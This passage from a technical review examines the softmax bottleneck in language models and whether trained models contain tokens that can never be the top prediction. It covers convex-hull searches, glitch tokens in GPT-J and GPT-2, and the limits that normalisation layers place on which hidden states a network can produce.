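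Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the output layer more directly. The study counted how often each token followed a given context in the public training data of Pythia, a family of open models. Izzo then replaced the network with a separate hidden state of 2,560 free numbers for each of about 84,000 contexts. An optimiser adjusted these hidden states and an unembedding matrix to fit the counted distributions, so only the bottleneck limited how closely they could fit.

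The fit was far closer than that of even the largest Pythia models at the end of training. On this sample, the output layer could therefore have expressed much better predictions than the networks produced, which suggests that most of the overall gap has causes other than a bottleneck. Izzo also found that the models did badly on frequent contexts with many plausible next tokens, where we might expect a bottleneck to cause errors.

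Izzo concludes that the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues doesn't hold, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It measured closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Errors in very unlikely tokens barely affect this distance, though they can raise the rank of the logarithmic table as much as errors in likely tokens can. The counted distributions also contain many zeros, so the table isn't defined for them. A good fit in total variation is therefore compatible with a high exact rank, but it suggests that the rank matters little for the likely tokens.

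The sample of 84,000 contexts is also small. A Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions in training, and the contexts for all of them have to share one unembedding matrix. Izzo points out that the sampled contexts occur about 254 billion times in the data, so they reflect a lot of text. But most of those occurrences are repetitions, and Izzo leaves open whether an equally good fit would exist for many more contexts.

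Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a low-rank pattern that extends beyond single tokens. They built a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the logit the model assigns to that token after the prompt and continuation, minus the average logit. They used up to 10,000 prompts and as many continuations, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

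The output layer doesn't force this table to have a low rank. The columns for any one continuation have rank at most d, but the network computes new hidden states for every continuation, so different continuations could require entirely different patterns. Golowich and colleagues still found that low-rank tables approximated the full ones well in a wide range of models. For OLMo-7B, an open model, the error fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, at almost the same rate for small and large tables.

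The singular values for OLMo-7B fell gradually, with no sharp cutoff. They were roughly proportional to their position raised to the power −0.54, so on that curve the thousandth is still about 2.5 per cent of the first. But the low-rank approximation was good enough to generate text. The team wrote a prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, and could then produce a coherent continuation of the original prompt by querying the model only on the others.

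The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared early, so the models acquired it by learning from text. It could reflect a regularity of language or a tendency of training to find simple solutions. The tables contain only model outputs, which aren't enough to distinguish these explanations or to measure how much of the true distribution the models miss.

### The most likely tokens

A high rank would do little harm if the errors fell on tokens that rarely occur. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely*, proved that even a layer with random unembedding vectors can give accurate probabilities to a rather large number of the top tokens. Their experiments with random and trained matrices supported the result.

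A rough calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose a layer has 262,144 tokens and 2,560 dimensions, and every coordinate of every unembedding vector comes from a standard normal distribution. Requiring ten chosen tokens to have a logit of 15 gives ten equations in 2,560 unknowns, which have many solutions. The shortest solution has length just under one, so the other tokens' logits are typically between about −1 and 1. The ten tokens then share about 99 per cent of the probability, and we can divide it among them in any proportions by adjusting their logits.

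Fixing the ten logits leaves 2,550 free dimensions, far too few to set the proportions among the other 262,134 tokens independently. The bottleneck therefore remains, but it mainly affects the last one per cent of the probability.

The previous section showed that in a layer without biases, not every set of more than d/2 tokens can share first place, so the layer can't give every such set arbitrary probabilities. Basri and Jacobs also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained output matrix can specify.

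Basri and Jacobs conclude that their results raise doubts about whether the bottleneck significantly limits language models. Other researchers still treat it as a real constraint. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites Basri and Jacobs among the works showing that the bottleneck partly limits expressivity in practice. Both views are defensible because Basri and Jacobs's paper contains limits as well as guarantees, but its main result is that the output layer can handle the likely tokens well.

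### Errors in unlikely tokens

Finlayson and colleagues looked for errors among the less likely tokens. In one example, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1,600 dimensions, predicts the token after "Taylor". "Swift" has the highest probability, 0.43. Further down the list, the fragment "Sw" has 0.0022, more than the plausible surname "Hanson" with 0.0017. They suggest that the probability of "Sw" is too high because its unembedding vector points in a similar direction to that of "Swift", so a hidden state that raises the probability of one also raises that of the other.

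A filter that keeps all tokens above some probability can't remove "Sw" and keep "Hanson". Finlayson and colleagues designed a filter that can, based on the rule that training matches the average unembedding vector. After the model draws a token, their program searches for a distribution with the same average vector as the model's output but zero probability for that token. To keep this distribution reasonably close to the output, no probability in it may exceed the model's by more than a chosen factor. If such a distribution exists, the token's probability may be only a side effect of the bottleneck, so the program rejects the token and draws again. If none exists and the assumptions hold, the token's true probability must be above zero.

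In a small worked example, the model has one dimension, three tokens with vectors 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the output (0.33, 0.50, 0.17). The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) has almost exactly the same average vector, and each of its probabilities is within the example's limit of 1.9 times the model's. Because this distribution gives the first token zero probability, the program rejects that token. It keeps the third, although the model gives that token only about half the probability of the first.

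Solving the full problem for GPT-2 took over a minute per token, so the team replaced the equations for the average vector with a much smaller set, typically 20. With strict filtering, the new method scored 1.8 to 2.8 points out of 100 higher than an ordinary filter on similarity to human text, across all four sizes of GPT-2 tested. Adding more equations raised the score further, which suggests that the gain came from information about the bottleneck. But with each method at its best setting, neither was consistently better across model sizes, and human judges preferred the new method only narrowly, by 43 per cent to 38 in one comparison and 48 to 47 in another.

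Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck seems to cause so few problems because most systems that sample text already discard unlikely tokens, for example with a top-p filter, which removes many of the errors. Setting the discarded tokens' probabilities to zero also breaks the identities. The rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probabilities stopped growing at 1,600, however many contexts the team added, but after filtering it continued to rise far beyond that.

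Filtering fits well with the result of Basri and Jacobs, since it keeps the tokens whose probabilities the layer can represent and drops most of the rest. However, a threshold that removes "Sw" after "Taylor" also removes "Hanson", which is a valid continuation.

### Small models

The strongest evidence that the limit affects overall performance comes from small models. Godey and colleagues studied the Pythia models in 2024 and found that those with up to 410 million parameters began to get worse late in training, even on text like their training data. The accuracy of the 160-million-parameter model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 40.3 per cent at its best checkpoint to 38 per cent at the end. The singular values of the small models' unembedding matrices had been growing more equal, which suggests that the matrices were using their dimensions more fully,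 but at about the time performance fell, a few values abruptly came to dominate. This did not happen in the larger models.

The timing alone doesn't show that the bottleneck caused the decline. In a more direct test, Godey and colleagues froze several trained networks and trained new output layers of limited rank for them on about 150 million tokens. Performance fell noticeably once the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of network size. That is much lower than the 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions in their table of four-token contexts. They also observed that a layer could approximate the original unembedding matrix quite poorly before its predictions suffered.

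The test may overestimate how many dimensions a network needs. The original networks had learned to spread information over all the dimensions of their hidden states, so a layer of lower rank has to discard some of it. A network trained with a narrow layer from the start might arrange the information to fit in fewer dimensions.

All five models in the first section's comparison have at least 2,560 dimensions, well above the threshold, so this result gives little reason to expect a large loss in them. A loss at low rank could also come from how the network trains. Godey and Artzi argued in 2026 that a narrow output layer compresses the error signal the rest of the network learns from, which could slow training even where the layer can express the right answer.

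## Searches for unargmaxable tokens in trained models

Whether a model has unargmaxable tokens depends on the positions of its unembedding vectors after training, so researchers have to inspect each trained model. Exact searches of about 150 models have found such tokens in only one family of translation systems. Reports of unargmaxable tokens in the language models GPT-J and GPT-2 rest on weaker evidence.

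### Why researchers test one token at a time

The direct approach would be to compute the convex hull of all the unembedding vectors and list its corners. The standard program for this, Quickhull, keeps a list of the hull's flat sides, or facets. The hull of 10,000 points has at most 19,996 facets in three dimensions, but it can have about 8 × 10¹⁷ in ten. Most hulls have far fewer, but the number still grows very fast with the dimension. Demeter and colleagues found Quickhull too slow to use above ten dimensions, and the smallest models they wanted to test had 50.

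Finding the facets is also unnecessary, because one hidden state or one set of weights is enough to show whether a token has a region. A linear programme, which looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions, can test one token without computing the hull. It has d unknowns and V − 1 conditions. But a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would need 30,000 programmes, each with about 30,000 conditions, so researchers have looked for quicker tests that deal with most tokens first.

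### Two small language models

In 2020, Demeter and colleagues tested two kinds of recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. The AWD-LSTM has an ordinary softmax layer. The mixture of softmaxes computes several hidden states for each context and averages the resulting distributions. The team trained both kinds with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles.

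Without biases, averaging several softmaxes can't make a token inside the hull more probable than every other token. In each softmax, the token's probability is a weighted geometric mean of other tokens' probabilities, with the same weights every time. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and averaging the softmaxes preserves this inequality, so some other token is at least as probable in the mixture.

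Demeter and colleagues' detector uses the arrows from one word's vector to all the others. The word can get the highest score only in directions more than 90 degrees away from every arrow. The detector rules out the directions within a somewhat smaller angle of each arrow and flags the word as inside the hull if no direction is left.

In the toy model, the arrows from D to A, B and C point at about 0, 127 and 233 degrees. If each arrow rules out every direction within 70 degrees of it, the three ranges cover the whole circle, so the detector flags D. The arrows from A all point to the left, between 146 and 214 degrees. They don't rule out the directions on the right, so the detector doesn't flag A.

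In 50 or more dimensions there are too many directions to list, so the detector rounds angles to 256 steps. Demeter and colleagues checked it against Quickhull on the first ten dimensions of one mixture model. Nearly all the words it flagged were inside the hull, but it found only 68 per cent of the words inside.

The detector flagged between 2,009 and 6,155 words in each of the six full models. These counts don't measure how common unargmaxable words are, because Demeter and colleagues chose the detector's angle separately for each model, as the smallest one that flagged at least 1,000 words.

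The experiment is more informative about how the flagged words behave. Demeter and colleagues recorded the highest probability the model gave each word anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest values in each group. For comparison, they did the same with a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences. It uses no vectors, so no word can be inside a hull. The table gives the averages in per cent.

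| Model | d | Words not flagged | Random words | Flagged words | Flagged words, trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 44.3 | 8.1 | 0.004 | 20.7 |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 89.2 | 31.3 | 0.018 | 15.6 |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 99.0 | 43.3 | 0.113 | 12.5 |
| Mixture | 50 | 76.5 | 22.9 | 0.4 | 16.8 |
| Mixture | 100 | 92.9 | 50.5 | 8.6 | 22.6 |
| Mixture | 200 | 97.3 | 51.4 | 40.0 | 30.9 |

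The AWD-LSTM results fit the theorem well. The trigram model shows that the flagged words are fairly predictable in some contexts, but the network hardly ever gave them a probability of even one per cent. Short vectors don't fully explain the difference, because among words with vectors of similar length in the 100-dimensional mixture, the average was 1.4 per cent for flagged words and 4.1 per cent for the others.

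The 200-dimensional mixture fits much less well. Without biases, a word inside the hull can't have a probability above one half, and its maximum is usually far lower. An average of 40 per cent therefore suggests that many of the words the detector flagged in this model were not inside the hull.

Demeter and colleagues also combined the 100-dimensional mixture with the trigram model. They gave the trigram model's probabilities a weight of 0.2 in contexts that had preceded at least one flagged word in the training text, and used the network alone everywhere else. On test text, perplexity fell from 645.6 to 306.7 for flagged words, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 overall. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the hull, since a second model often helps with rare words, and they don't report the same test on comparable words that the detector had not flagged.

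### Reflections

Grivas and colleagues wanted a definite answer for every token, in larger models and with biases included. Their 2022 method first tries to find a hidden state where the token wins. It starts at the token's own vector. If another token wins there, the program reflects the trial point across the border between the two, as in a mirror. If the target is token t and the current winner is token i, the new point is

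h − 2·[(W_t − W_i)·h + b_t − b_i] / |W_t − W_i|² · (W_t − W_i)

The reflection reverses the gap between the two logits, so the target's logit is now higher than the old winner's by as much as it was lower before. If a third token has a higher logit than the target at the new point, the program reflects again, across the border between the target and that token.

Token E, the fifth token added to the toy vocabulary in an earlier section, shows how repeated reflection can find a point where a token wins. At its own vector, (1, 0.8), E scores 1.64 and A scores 2. Reflecting that point across the border with A gives (0.56, 1.15), where E scores 1.48 and A scores 1.12, but B scores 1.74. Reflecting the new point across the border with B gives (0.75, 1.04), where E wins with 1.58, against 1.50 for A and 1.32 for B.

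For D, in the original vocabulary of four tokens, the search never ends. The table shows its first steps.

| Trial point | Winner | Winner's logit | D's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | A | 1 | 0.25 |
| (−0.5, 0) | B, tied with C | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| (−0.14, −0.48) | C | 1.10 | −0.07 |
| (0.42, 0.27) | A | 0.84 | 0.21 |

Without biases, all the borders pass through the origin, so a reflection never changes the trial point's distance from the origin. In the search for D, the point therefore keeps jumping around a circle of radius 0.5. Grivas and colleagues stopped the search after 2,500 steps and passed the token to a linear programme.

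### The largest ball in a region

A failed search doesn't prove that a region is empty, because the reflections may simply have missed it. The linear programme settles the question by looking for the largest ball that fits inside the region. For token t, it finds the hidden state h and the radius r that

maximise r subject to (W_j − W_t)·h + r|W_j − W_t| ≤ b_t − b_j for every other token j

If r were zero, each condition would only require token t to score at least as high as token j. The extra term keeps h at least a distance r from the border between them. If the largest possible r is positive, the token has a region, and that r measures the region's width. Cones can contain balls of any size, so Grivas and colleagues also required every coordinate of h to lie between −100 and 100.

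For D, the lengths |W_j − W_t| are 1.5 for A and 2.5 each for B and C. Multiplying the three conditions by D's weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ and adding them cancels every term containing h and leaves 2r ≤ 0. No ball fits, so D's region is empty. With a bias of 0.3 for D, the same sum gives 2r ≤ 0.3, so r is at most 0.15. The circle inscribed in D's triangular region has exactly this radius and is centred at (0.05, 0).

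In practice, a computer can't distinguish an extremely thin region from an empty one. According to Grivas's 2024 thesis, a token counted as argmaxable only if the radius exceeded 10⁻⁸.

The reflection search never misses an unargmaxable token, because no hidden state predicts one. Its only possible error is to fail to find a hidden state that predicts a token that has a region. The detector of Demeter and colleagues had the opposite weakness in their ten-dimensional check, where it flagged few words wrongly but missed about a third of those inside the hull. The documentation for the code, available as Ecosyste.ms' *Unargmaxable* (2022), describes a script that compares both stages with Quickhull on random vectors in fewer than ten dimensions.

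### Results for 150 models

Grivas and colleagues ran the method on seven language models and 143 translation models. It took three days on one desktop computer.

The seven language models were GPT-2 and two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, and none had an unargmaxable token. The reflection search found a winning hidden state for every token, in fewer than 1.2 steps on average, so the linear programme was unnecessary. Only GPT-2 is designed to write text from left to right. The other six fill in missing words, although developers also use their top predictions as answers to questions.

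The translation models came from four sources, and all 13 with unargmaxable tokens came from one of them.

| Source | Models with unargmaxable tokens | d | Output biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 13 of 32 | 512 | Yes |
| FAIR (Facebook) | 0 of 4 | 1,024 | No |
| University of Edinburgh | 0 of 82 | 500 or 512 | Yes |
| Bergamot project | 0 of 25 | 256, 512 or 1,024 | Yes |

It isn't clear why the Helsinki models differ from the others. They use one matrix for the encoder input, the decoder input and the output, but so do the Bergamot models, which also have biases. Some Bergamot models have half as many dimensions as the Helsinki models. Grivas and colleagues decline to name a cause because the models differ in too many ways.

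For the Helsinki models, Grivas and colleagues examined only tokens in the script of the target language and left out those with digits or punctuation. The counts for the 13 models range from 1 to 184 and add up to 584, with a token counted once for each model in which it appears. The number of different tokens is uncertain because they give it as 427 but write in the same sentence that 307 of 476 are single characters. The 2024 thesis repeats both figures.

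Most of the remaining tokens are also of little use, such as the marker for unknown text and strings of oddly accented letters. Only two are recognisable parts of words: "erecti", in the Bulgarian-to-English model, and "Предварительны", most of the Russian word for "preliminary", in the English-to-Russian model. The tokenizer produced both, but it normally splits the words that contain them in other ways. "Erecti" occurred in the training text mainly in misspellings and rare medical terms. The models can still write the words with other tokens, and Grivas and colleagues conclude that the effect on translation quality is probably negligible.

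Some of the 584 cases probably do have regions. For the Arabic-to-English model, Grivas and colleagues list 40 tokens for which the reflection search failed, but 184 that the linear programme found unargmaxable. Their code also passed a token to the linear programme if the reflections found a winning state with a coordinate above 100 or below −100. This most likely explains at least 144 of the 184 tokens. If so, those tokens win at some hidden states, but only outside the range that the linear programme searched.

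The same pattern appears in the Russian-to-English model, with 90 failures and 159 unargmaxable tokens, and in the French-to-Russian model, with 34 failures and 43 unargmaxable tokens. If the explanation is right, at least 222 of the 584 cases aren't strictly unargmaxable.

The limit of 100 is still reasonable in practice. Grivas and colleagues ran 10 million sentence pairs through two of the affected models and recorded the hidden states. The coordinates ranged from −95.4 to 94.4 in the English-to-Russian model and from −57.5 to 58.9 in the Bulgarian-to-English one. A token that scores highest only far outside such a range will never be the top prediction in real use.

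### Tokens that were hard to find

The number of steps the reflection search takes also roughly indicates how hard a region is to find. Rare tokens generally took more steps than common ones. In FAIR's English-to-German model, the search failed for 184 tokens, but the linear programme then found a region for all of them.

The search results also depend on the model's random starting values. The Edinburgh team trained several copies of its Chinese-to-English model that differed only in these values. The search failed for 8 tokens in one copy, 3 in another and 366 in a third, although all of these tokens turned out to have regions.

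A model's number of dimensions was a poor guide to how hard it was to check. Bergamot's small models, which learned to imitate larger ones, were easier to check than the larger models, even when they had 256 dimensions and the larger ones had 1,024. Grivas and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a region that is hard to find with their search may also be hard for a network to learn to reach, since training is also a step-by-step search.

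Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found no word inside the hull of the others in two more language models, their own with a vocabulary of about 33,000 and an earlier one with about 260,000. They were studying why predictions improve when a model looks up similar passages in its training text and adjusts its next-word probabilities accordingly. One possible explanation was that this lets words inside the hull become the most probable, but neither model had such words, so the improvement must have had other causes.

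### Glitch tokens in GPT-J

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to tokens that GPT models seemed unable to repeat. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, they describe clustering token vectors and looking up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same few strange strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When users asked ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp", it confused the token with the word "distribute".

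The odd tokens' vectors were also among the closest to the average of the whole vocabulary, which suggested they might lie inside the hull. A follow-up experiment tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 50,257 usable tokens and 4,096 dimensions. The experimenter drew 3 million random directions and recorded which token had the largest dot product with each.

One token won 1,760 times and 510 tokens never won, whereas each would have won about 60 times if all the tokens had equally large regions. The 510 included " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 of the 132 other odd tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list. About 64 per cent of the odd tokens therefore never won, compared with one per cent of the whole vocabulary. As a control, the experimenter replaced GPT-J's vectors with random ones, and all 50,257 won at least 16 times.

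The control rules out sampling chance as the reason 510 tokens never won. Their regions must be much smaller than average, but they needn't be empty. For example, token E in the toy model has a wedge of about 8 degrees, or 2 per cent of all directions. It would win none of 100 random directions about 12 per cent of the time.

If a token wins in a fraction f of all directions, the chance that it never wins in n draws is (1 − f)ⁿ. A token whose region covers one direction in 3 million would therefore have no wins in 3 million draws 37 per cent of the time. So when a token never wins in 3 million draws, we can be reasonably confident only that its region covers less than about one direction in a million.

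In thousands of dimensions, a region can be far smaller than that even when it is easy to construct a hidden state inside it. Suppose 50,257 vectors are all at right angles to each other, and one is half as long as the rest. At a hidden state that points along the short vector, its token has a positive logit and every other token has a logit of zero, so the short vector's token wins. But it would win for only about two in 10¹⁵ random directions. A short vector near the centre of the vocabulary can therefore be a corner of the hull, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

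GPT-J's behaviour suggests the same. The first 93 tokens in its vocabulary are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, and 72 of them never won. But a working language model constantly predicts full stops, commas, brackets, quotation marks and digits, and many single letters in computer code. That is more than the 21 characters that won, so some of the tokens with no wins almost certainly have regions.

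The experiment also used the original GPT's formula, which has one matrix for input and output and no output biases. GPT-J has separate input and output matrices and adds output biases. The result therefore applies to GPT-J's predictions only if the tested vectors came from the output matrix. Even then, the biases could give some tokens inside the hull a region where they score highest.

A win is much stronger evidence than the absence of one, because a token that wins even once can't be inside the hull of the tested vectors. Of the odd tokens, 48 won at least once, so the experimenter concluded that the hull couldn't explain all the odd tokens but might explain many of them.

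### The dispute over GPT-2

Another post, *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens*, reports unargmaxable tokens in GPT-2, where Grivas and colleagues had found none. It first uses each token's own vector as the hidden state. In the smallest GPT-2, another token scored higher in 59 cases, and in nearly all of them that token was " pione", the beginning of "pioneer". Most of the 59 lower-scoring tokens stand for single bytes, and the rest include " externalTo" and " TheNitrome". The post calls such tokens "hard-to-speak".

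The post then applies a linear programme to the 14 hard-to-speak tokens that could be printed. For 11 of them, another token scored highest at the solution the programme returned, and the post concludes that these 11 are "unspeakable", meaning unargmaxable.

This conflicts with the 2022 search, which found a winning hidden state for every token in the same model. The 2022 result is stronger evidence, because a single winning state proves that the token has a region, whereas a linear programme can fail if set up wrongly.

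The code printed in the post contains an error. It requires the token's score to exceed every score in the vocabulary, including its own, by a small margin. No score can exceed itself, so the programme has no exact solution for any token, argmaxable or not. It seemed to have solutions only because the solver ignores violations of up to 10⁻⁷ by default. This explains why, in the post, the solver found no solution for " externalTo" with a margin of 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ but returned a false one with a margin of 1.00 × 10⁻⁷.

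The programme also maximises the token's logit instead of its lead over the other tokens, which tends to push the solution to the edge of the region. For token E in the toy model, with both coordinates limited to between −1 and 1, the highest logit in the region's closure is at (0.8, 1). That point is on the border with A, where both tokens score 1.6. The slightest numerical error could make A the winner there, although E does win inside its region. The largest-ball programme avoids this problem because it looks for a point as far from the borders as possible.

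The post's results for GPT-2 XL, the largest version, changed after publication. At first, 29 of its 33 printable hard-to-speak tokens won at the solutions the programme found. According to a later addition, the programme had left out the biases, and with biases all 33 tokens are unspeakable.

This can't be right if the 29 wins were genuine. If a token can win without biases, its vector is a corner of the hull, so it still has an unbounded region whatever the biases are. Biases can move that region outside the range the programme searched, which covered only hidden states with coordinates between −1 and 1.

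The toy model shows the same effect. If A has a bias of 1, E never has the highest score in that small square. But at (6, 9), E scores 13.2, A scores 13 and B scores 12, so E still has a region.

GPT-2's own output layer has no biases. The biases in the test came from the software library the post used, which by default moves a constant from the final normalisation into the output layer.

The post now opens with a notice that a reader found an important bug in the code, and that there are probably more hard-to-speak tokens and fewer unspeakable ones than the text suggests. The notice doesn't explain the bug, and the post doesn't include the promised corrected results. The claim that GPT-2 has unargmaxable tokens therefore has no sound support, and the 2022 result remains unrefuted.

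Some tokens lose at their own vectors, which is compatible with that result because the reflection search often starts at such a vector and then finds a nearby point where the token wins. But the number of hard-to-speak tokens is less meaningful than it seems, because it depends on where the origin is. Adding (1, 2.2) to every vector in the toy model changes no prediction, but it moves E's vector to (2, 3). E scores 13 there, while A and B each score 12.6, so E is no longer hard to speak.

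### Newer models

The exact searches described so far cover only models released before 2024. Grivas's 2024 thesis reports results for the same 150 models and adds no newer language models.

The older results give some reason for optimism. The smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa has about 250,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions. That is more than 300 tokens per dimension, about three times the highest ratio among the recent models compared in the first section, yet every token could still get the highest score. Other models may not have the same result.

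Pappalardo found exact duplicates in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which shows that recent models can have tokens that never score higher than every other token. But the number of duplicates doesn't show how many other tokens lie inside the hull.

A full check of a current model should be feasible. For Gemma 4 E4B, testing all 262,144 tokens at their own vectors would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a modern data-centre GPU can do in seconds. Reflections would probably resolve most of the tokens that failed this test. The linear programmes for the remainder would need the most computation, since each has 262,143 conditions and 2,560 unknowns. The code from 2022 can load models from the public Hugging Face library, but according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, users may have to adapt it to models that store their output weights under unfamiliar names.

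## Tokens that have a region the network may not reach

The exact searches in the previous section looked for winning hidden states anywhere within a wide range. A model computes its hidden states from text and then usually normalises them, so it can produce far fewer hidden states, and perhaps none in a given token's region. The table lists four reasons a token might never appear in a model's greedy output.

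| Reason | What determines it |
|---|---|
| The region is empty | The unembedding vectors and biases |
| The region is not empty, but final normalisation allows no hidden state in it | The output layer and the normalisation step |
| Normalisation allows a winning hidden state, but no prompt leads to one | The whole network and every possible prompt |
| The network could produce a winning hidden state, but training never taught it to do so where the token belongs | The training text and how well the network learned from it |

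### What RMSNorm allows

After RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, the squares of its d numbers average one, so its length is √d. All such vectors lie on a sphere around the origin, and the learned factors stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) used this ellipsoid to identify which model had produced a given output. They compared outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss with the ellipsoids of all four models. Each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipsoid than to the others.

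In an output layer without biases, RMSNorm doesn't make any token unreachable. Each token's region is a cone of rays from the origin, and RMSNorm's outputs lie on an ellipsoid around the origin, which every ray crosses. So a token that has the highest logit anywhere also has it at some hidden state RMSNorm can produce. The only exception would be if a learned scale factor were exactly zero, which would flatten the ellipsoid.

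With biases, a region can lie entirely inside the ellipsoid. When D has a bias of 0.3 in the toy model, it has the highest logit in a small triangle around the origin, whose furthest corners are 0.36 from the origin. If the learned factors are 1, RMSNorm gives every hidden state a length of √2, or about 1.41, so D never has the highest logit. The triangle grows in proportion to the bias and reaches the circle of allowed hidden states only when the bias exceeds about 1.18. Different learned factors could also make D reachable. For example, a factor of 0.1 on the first coordinate turns the circle into a narrow ellipse that passes through the triangle at (0.14, 0).

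A region can also start too far from the origin for the network to reach. In the previous section's example, where A has a bias of 1, E wins only in a wedge whose tip is at (3, 5), about 5.83 from the origin. The wedge is infinite, but the circle of allowed hidden states doesn't meet it.

These examples suggest an exact test for whether a region meets the sphere. Each region is a single piece, so it crosses the sphere if it has one point inside and another outside. For a token at a corner of the hull with no duplicate, the region extends without limit and so always has points outside. We then need only check whether its nearest point to the origin is inside. Finding that point is a standard optimisation problem, slightly harder than a linear programme. For a token inside the hull that owes its region to a bias, we also need the region's furthest point, which is generally hard to find in many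 dimensions. If the learned factors differ, rescaling the coordinates first turns the ellipsoid back into a sphere.

The 2022 search did not include such a test. Grivas and colleagues noted that, with biases, the network may be unable to reach some regions, but they let every coordinate range from −100 to 100. In 512 dimensions, that allows vectors of any length up to about 2,263, while RMSNorm with factors of 1 would allow only a length of about 22.6. A token could therefore pass the search even if it wins only at hidden states that normalisation rules out.

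In practice, RMSNorm also adds a tiny constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves hidden states slightly inside the ellipsoid. D's triangle would then be reachable in principle, but with a typical constant of 0.00001, the vector entering the normalisation step would need a root mean square below about 0.0008 to reach it. Finlayson and colleagues found that the constant slightly distorted their estimate of the ellipsoid for a model with one million parameters, and that its effect shrinks in larger models.

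### What LayerNorm allows

LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. The coordinates then add up to zero, which removes one dimension. With only two coordinates, the only possible results are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In the toy model without biases, A wins at (1, −1) and B wins at (−1, 1). C never wins, although its wedge covers about 124 of the 360 degrees.

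The convex-hull theorem still applies if we ignore the missing direction. Along the line through (1, −1) and (−1, 1), C's vector lies between those of A and B, so C is inside the hull. Losing one dimension out of 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, matters far less than losing one out of two, but a token whose vector sticks out of the hull only in the missing direction would still become unreachable.

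LayerNorm usually also adds a learned vector β, which can move the ellipsoid off the origin. If we write s for the hidden state before this shift, token i's logit is

W_i·(s + β) + b_i = W_i·s + (W_i·β + b_i)

The shift therefore acts as an extra output bias of W_i·β, so a model with no biases in its output layer can still behave as if it had them. The software library moved this constant into GPT-2's output layer in the disputed test described in the previous section.

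A large shift in the hidden states can make most tokens unreachable. If we added (3, 0) to every hidden state on the toy model's circle of radius 1.41, the whole circle would lie inside A's wedge, and the model would always predict A. The 2022 search found a hidden state that makes each GPT-2 token the top prediction, but didn't require that state to lie on GPT-2's ellipsoid.

### From allowed hidden states to prompts

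Even if normalisation allows a hidden state, there may be no prompt that produces it. A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many prompts, so it can produce only finitely many hidden states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that even without a length limit, the possible prompts can be numbered one by one. Nearly all points on the ellipsoid therefore correspond to no prompt. A token may still be reachable, since only one hidden state in its region has to be produced by a prompt.

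The network's design would be no obstacle if its input could be any list of numbers instead of a sequence of tokens. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a block that normalises its input, computes on it and adds the result to the original vector can produce every possible output. To produce an output y, the block needs an input x that equals y minus whatever the block adds to x. Normalisation limits the size of that addition, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an x exists. A normalisation step at the end can almost always produce every point that its formula allows. But text can supply only the fixed vectors of the vocabulary, so the paper's result doesn't show that there is a prompt that leads to a given region.

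A forum post, *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)*, bounds the logits a transformer can produce. Each layer adds a vector of limited length, so the sum of these vectors is also limited, and so are the logits. If a region lies entirely outside the bound, the network can't reach it. As the post acknowledges, the bound can't show that any prompt reaches a particular point inside. The bound also leaves out final normalisation.

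In practice, the only simple way to show that a network can reach a region is to find a prompt that produces a hidden state there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* assumes for its proofs that a model can predict every token, and cites work from 2022 as evidence that this is likely. The search by Grivas and colleagues supports only part of that assumption, because they tested hidden states rather than prompts.

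### Tokens that lose at their own vector

In a layer without biases, token i loses at its own vector if some other token j satisfies

W_j·W_i > |W_i|²

This means that W_j extends further in the direction of W_i than W_i does. It typically happens to tokens with short vectors. Such a token may still have a region elsewhere, as E does, but that region can be hard to find during training.

When token i is the correct next token, training moves the hidden state in the direction

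W_i − Σ_j p_jW_j

which points from the current average of all the vectors, weighted by probability, to the correct token's vector. For E, starting from a hidden state of zero, this direction is (0.70, 0.64), which leads into A's region. The direction turns towards E's wedge only later, as A's probability grows.

Normalisation can prevent training from moving the hidden state into a token's region. Suppose E always follows a certain text, and training can produce any hidden state of length 1.41 for that text. E's probability is highest at (0.91, 1.08), where it is about 0.343. This point lies just outside E's wedge, and A's probability there is 0.358. Fully minimising the loss for this text would therefore leave A as the top prediction, although RMSNorm allows hidden states inside E's region.

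E has this problem because it sticks out of the hull by only 0.11. With a hidden state of length 1.41, E's logit can exceed the next highest by at most 0.16, which makes E at most about 1.17 times as probable as the runner-up. Larger learned factors in the normalisation step would lengthen the hidden states and eventually move the best hidden state for E into E's wedge.

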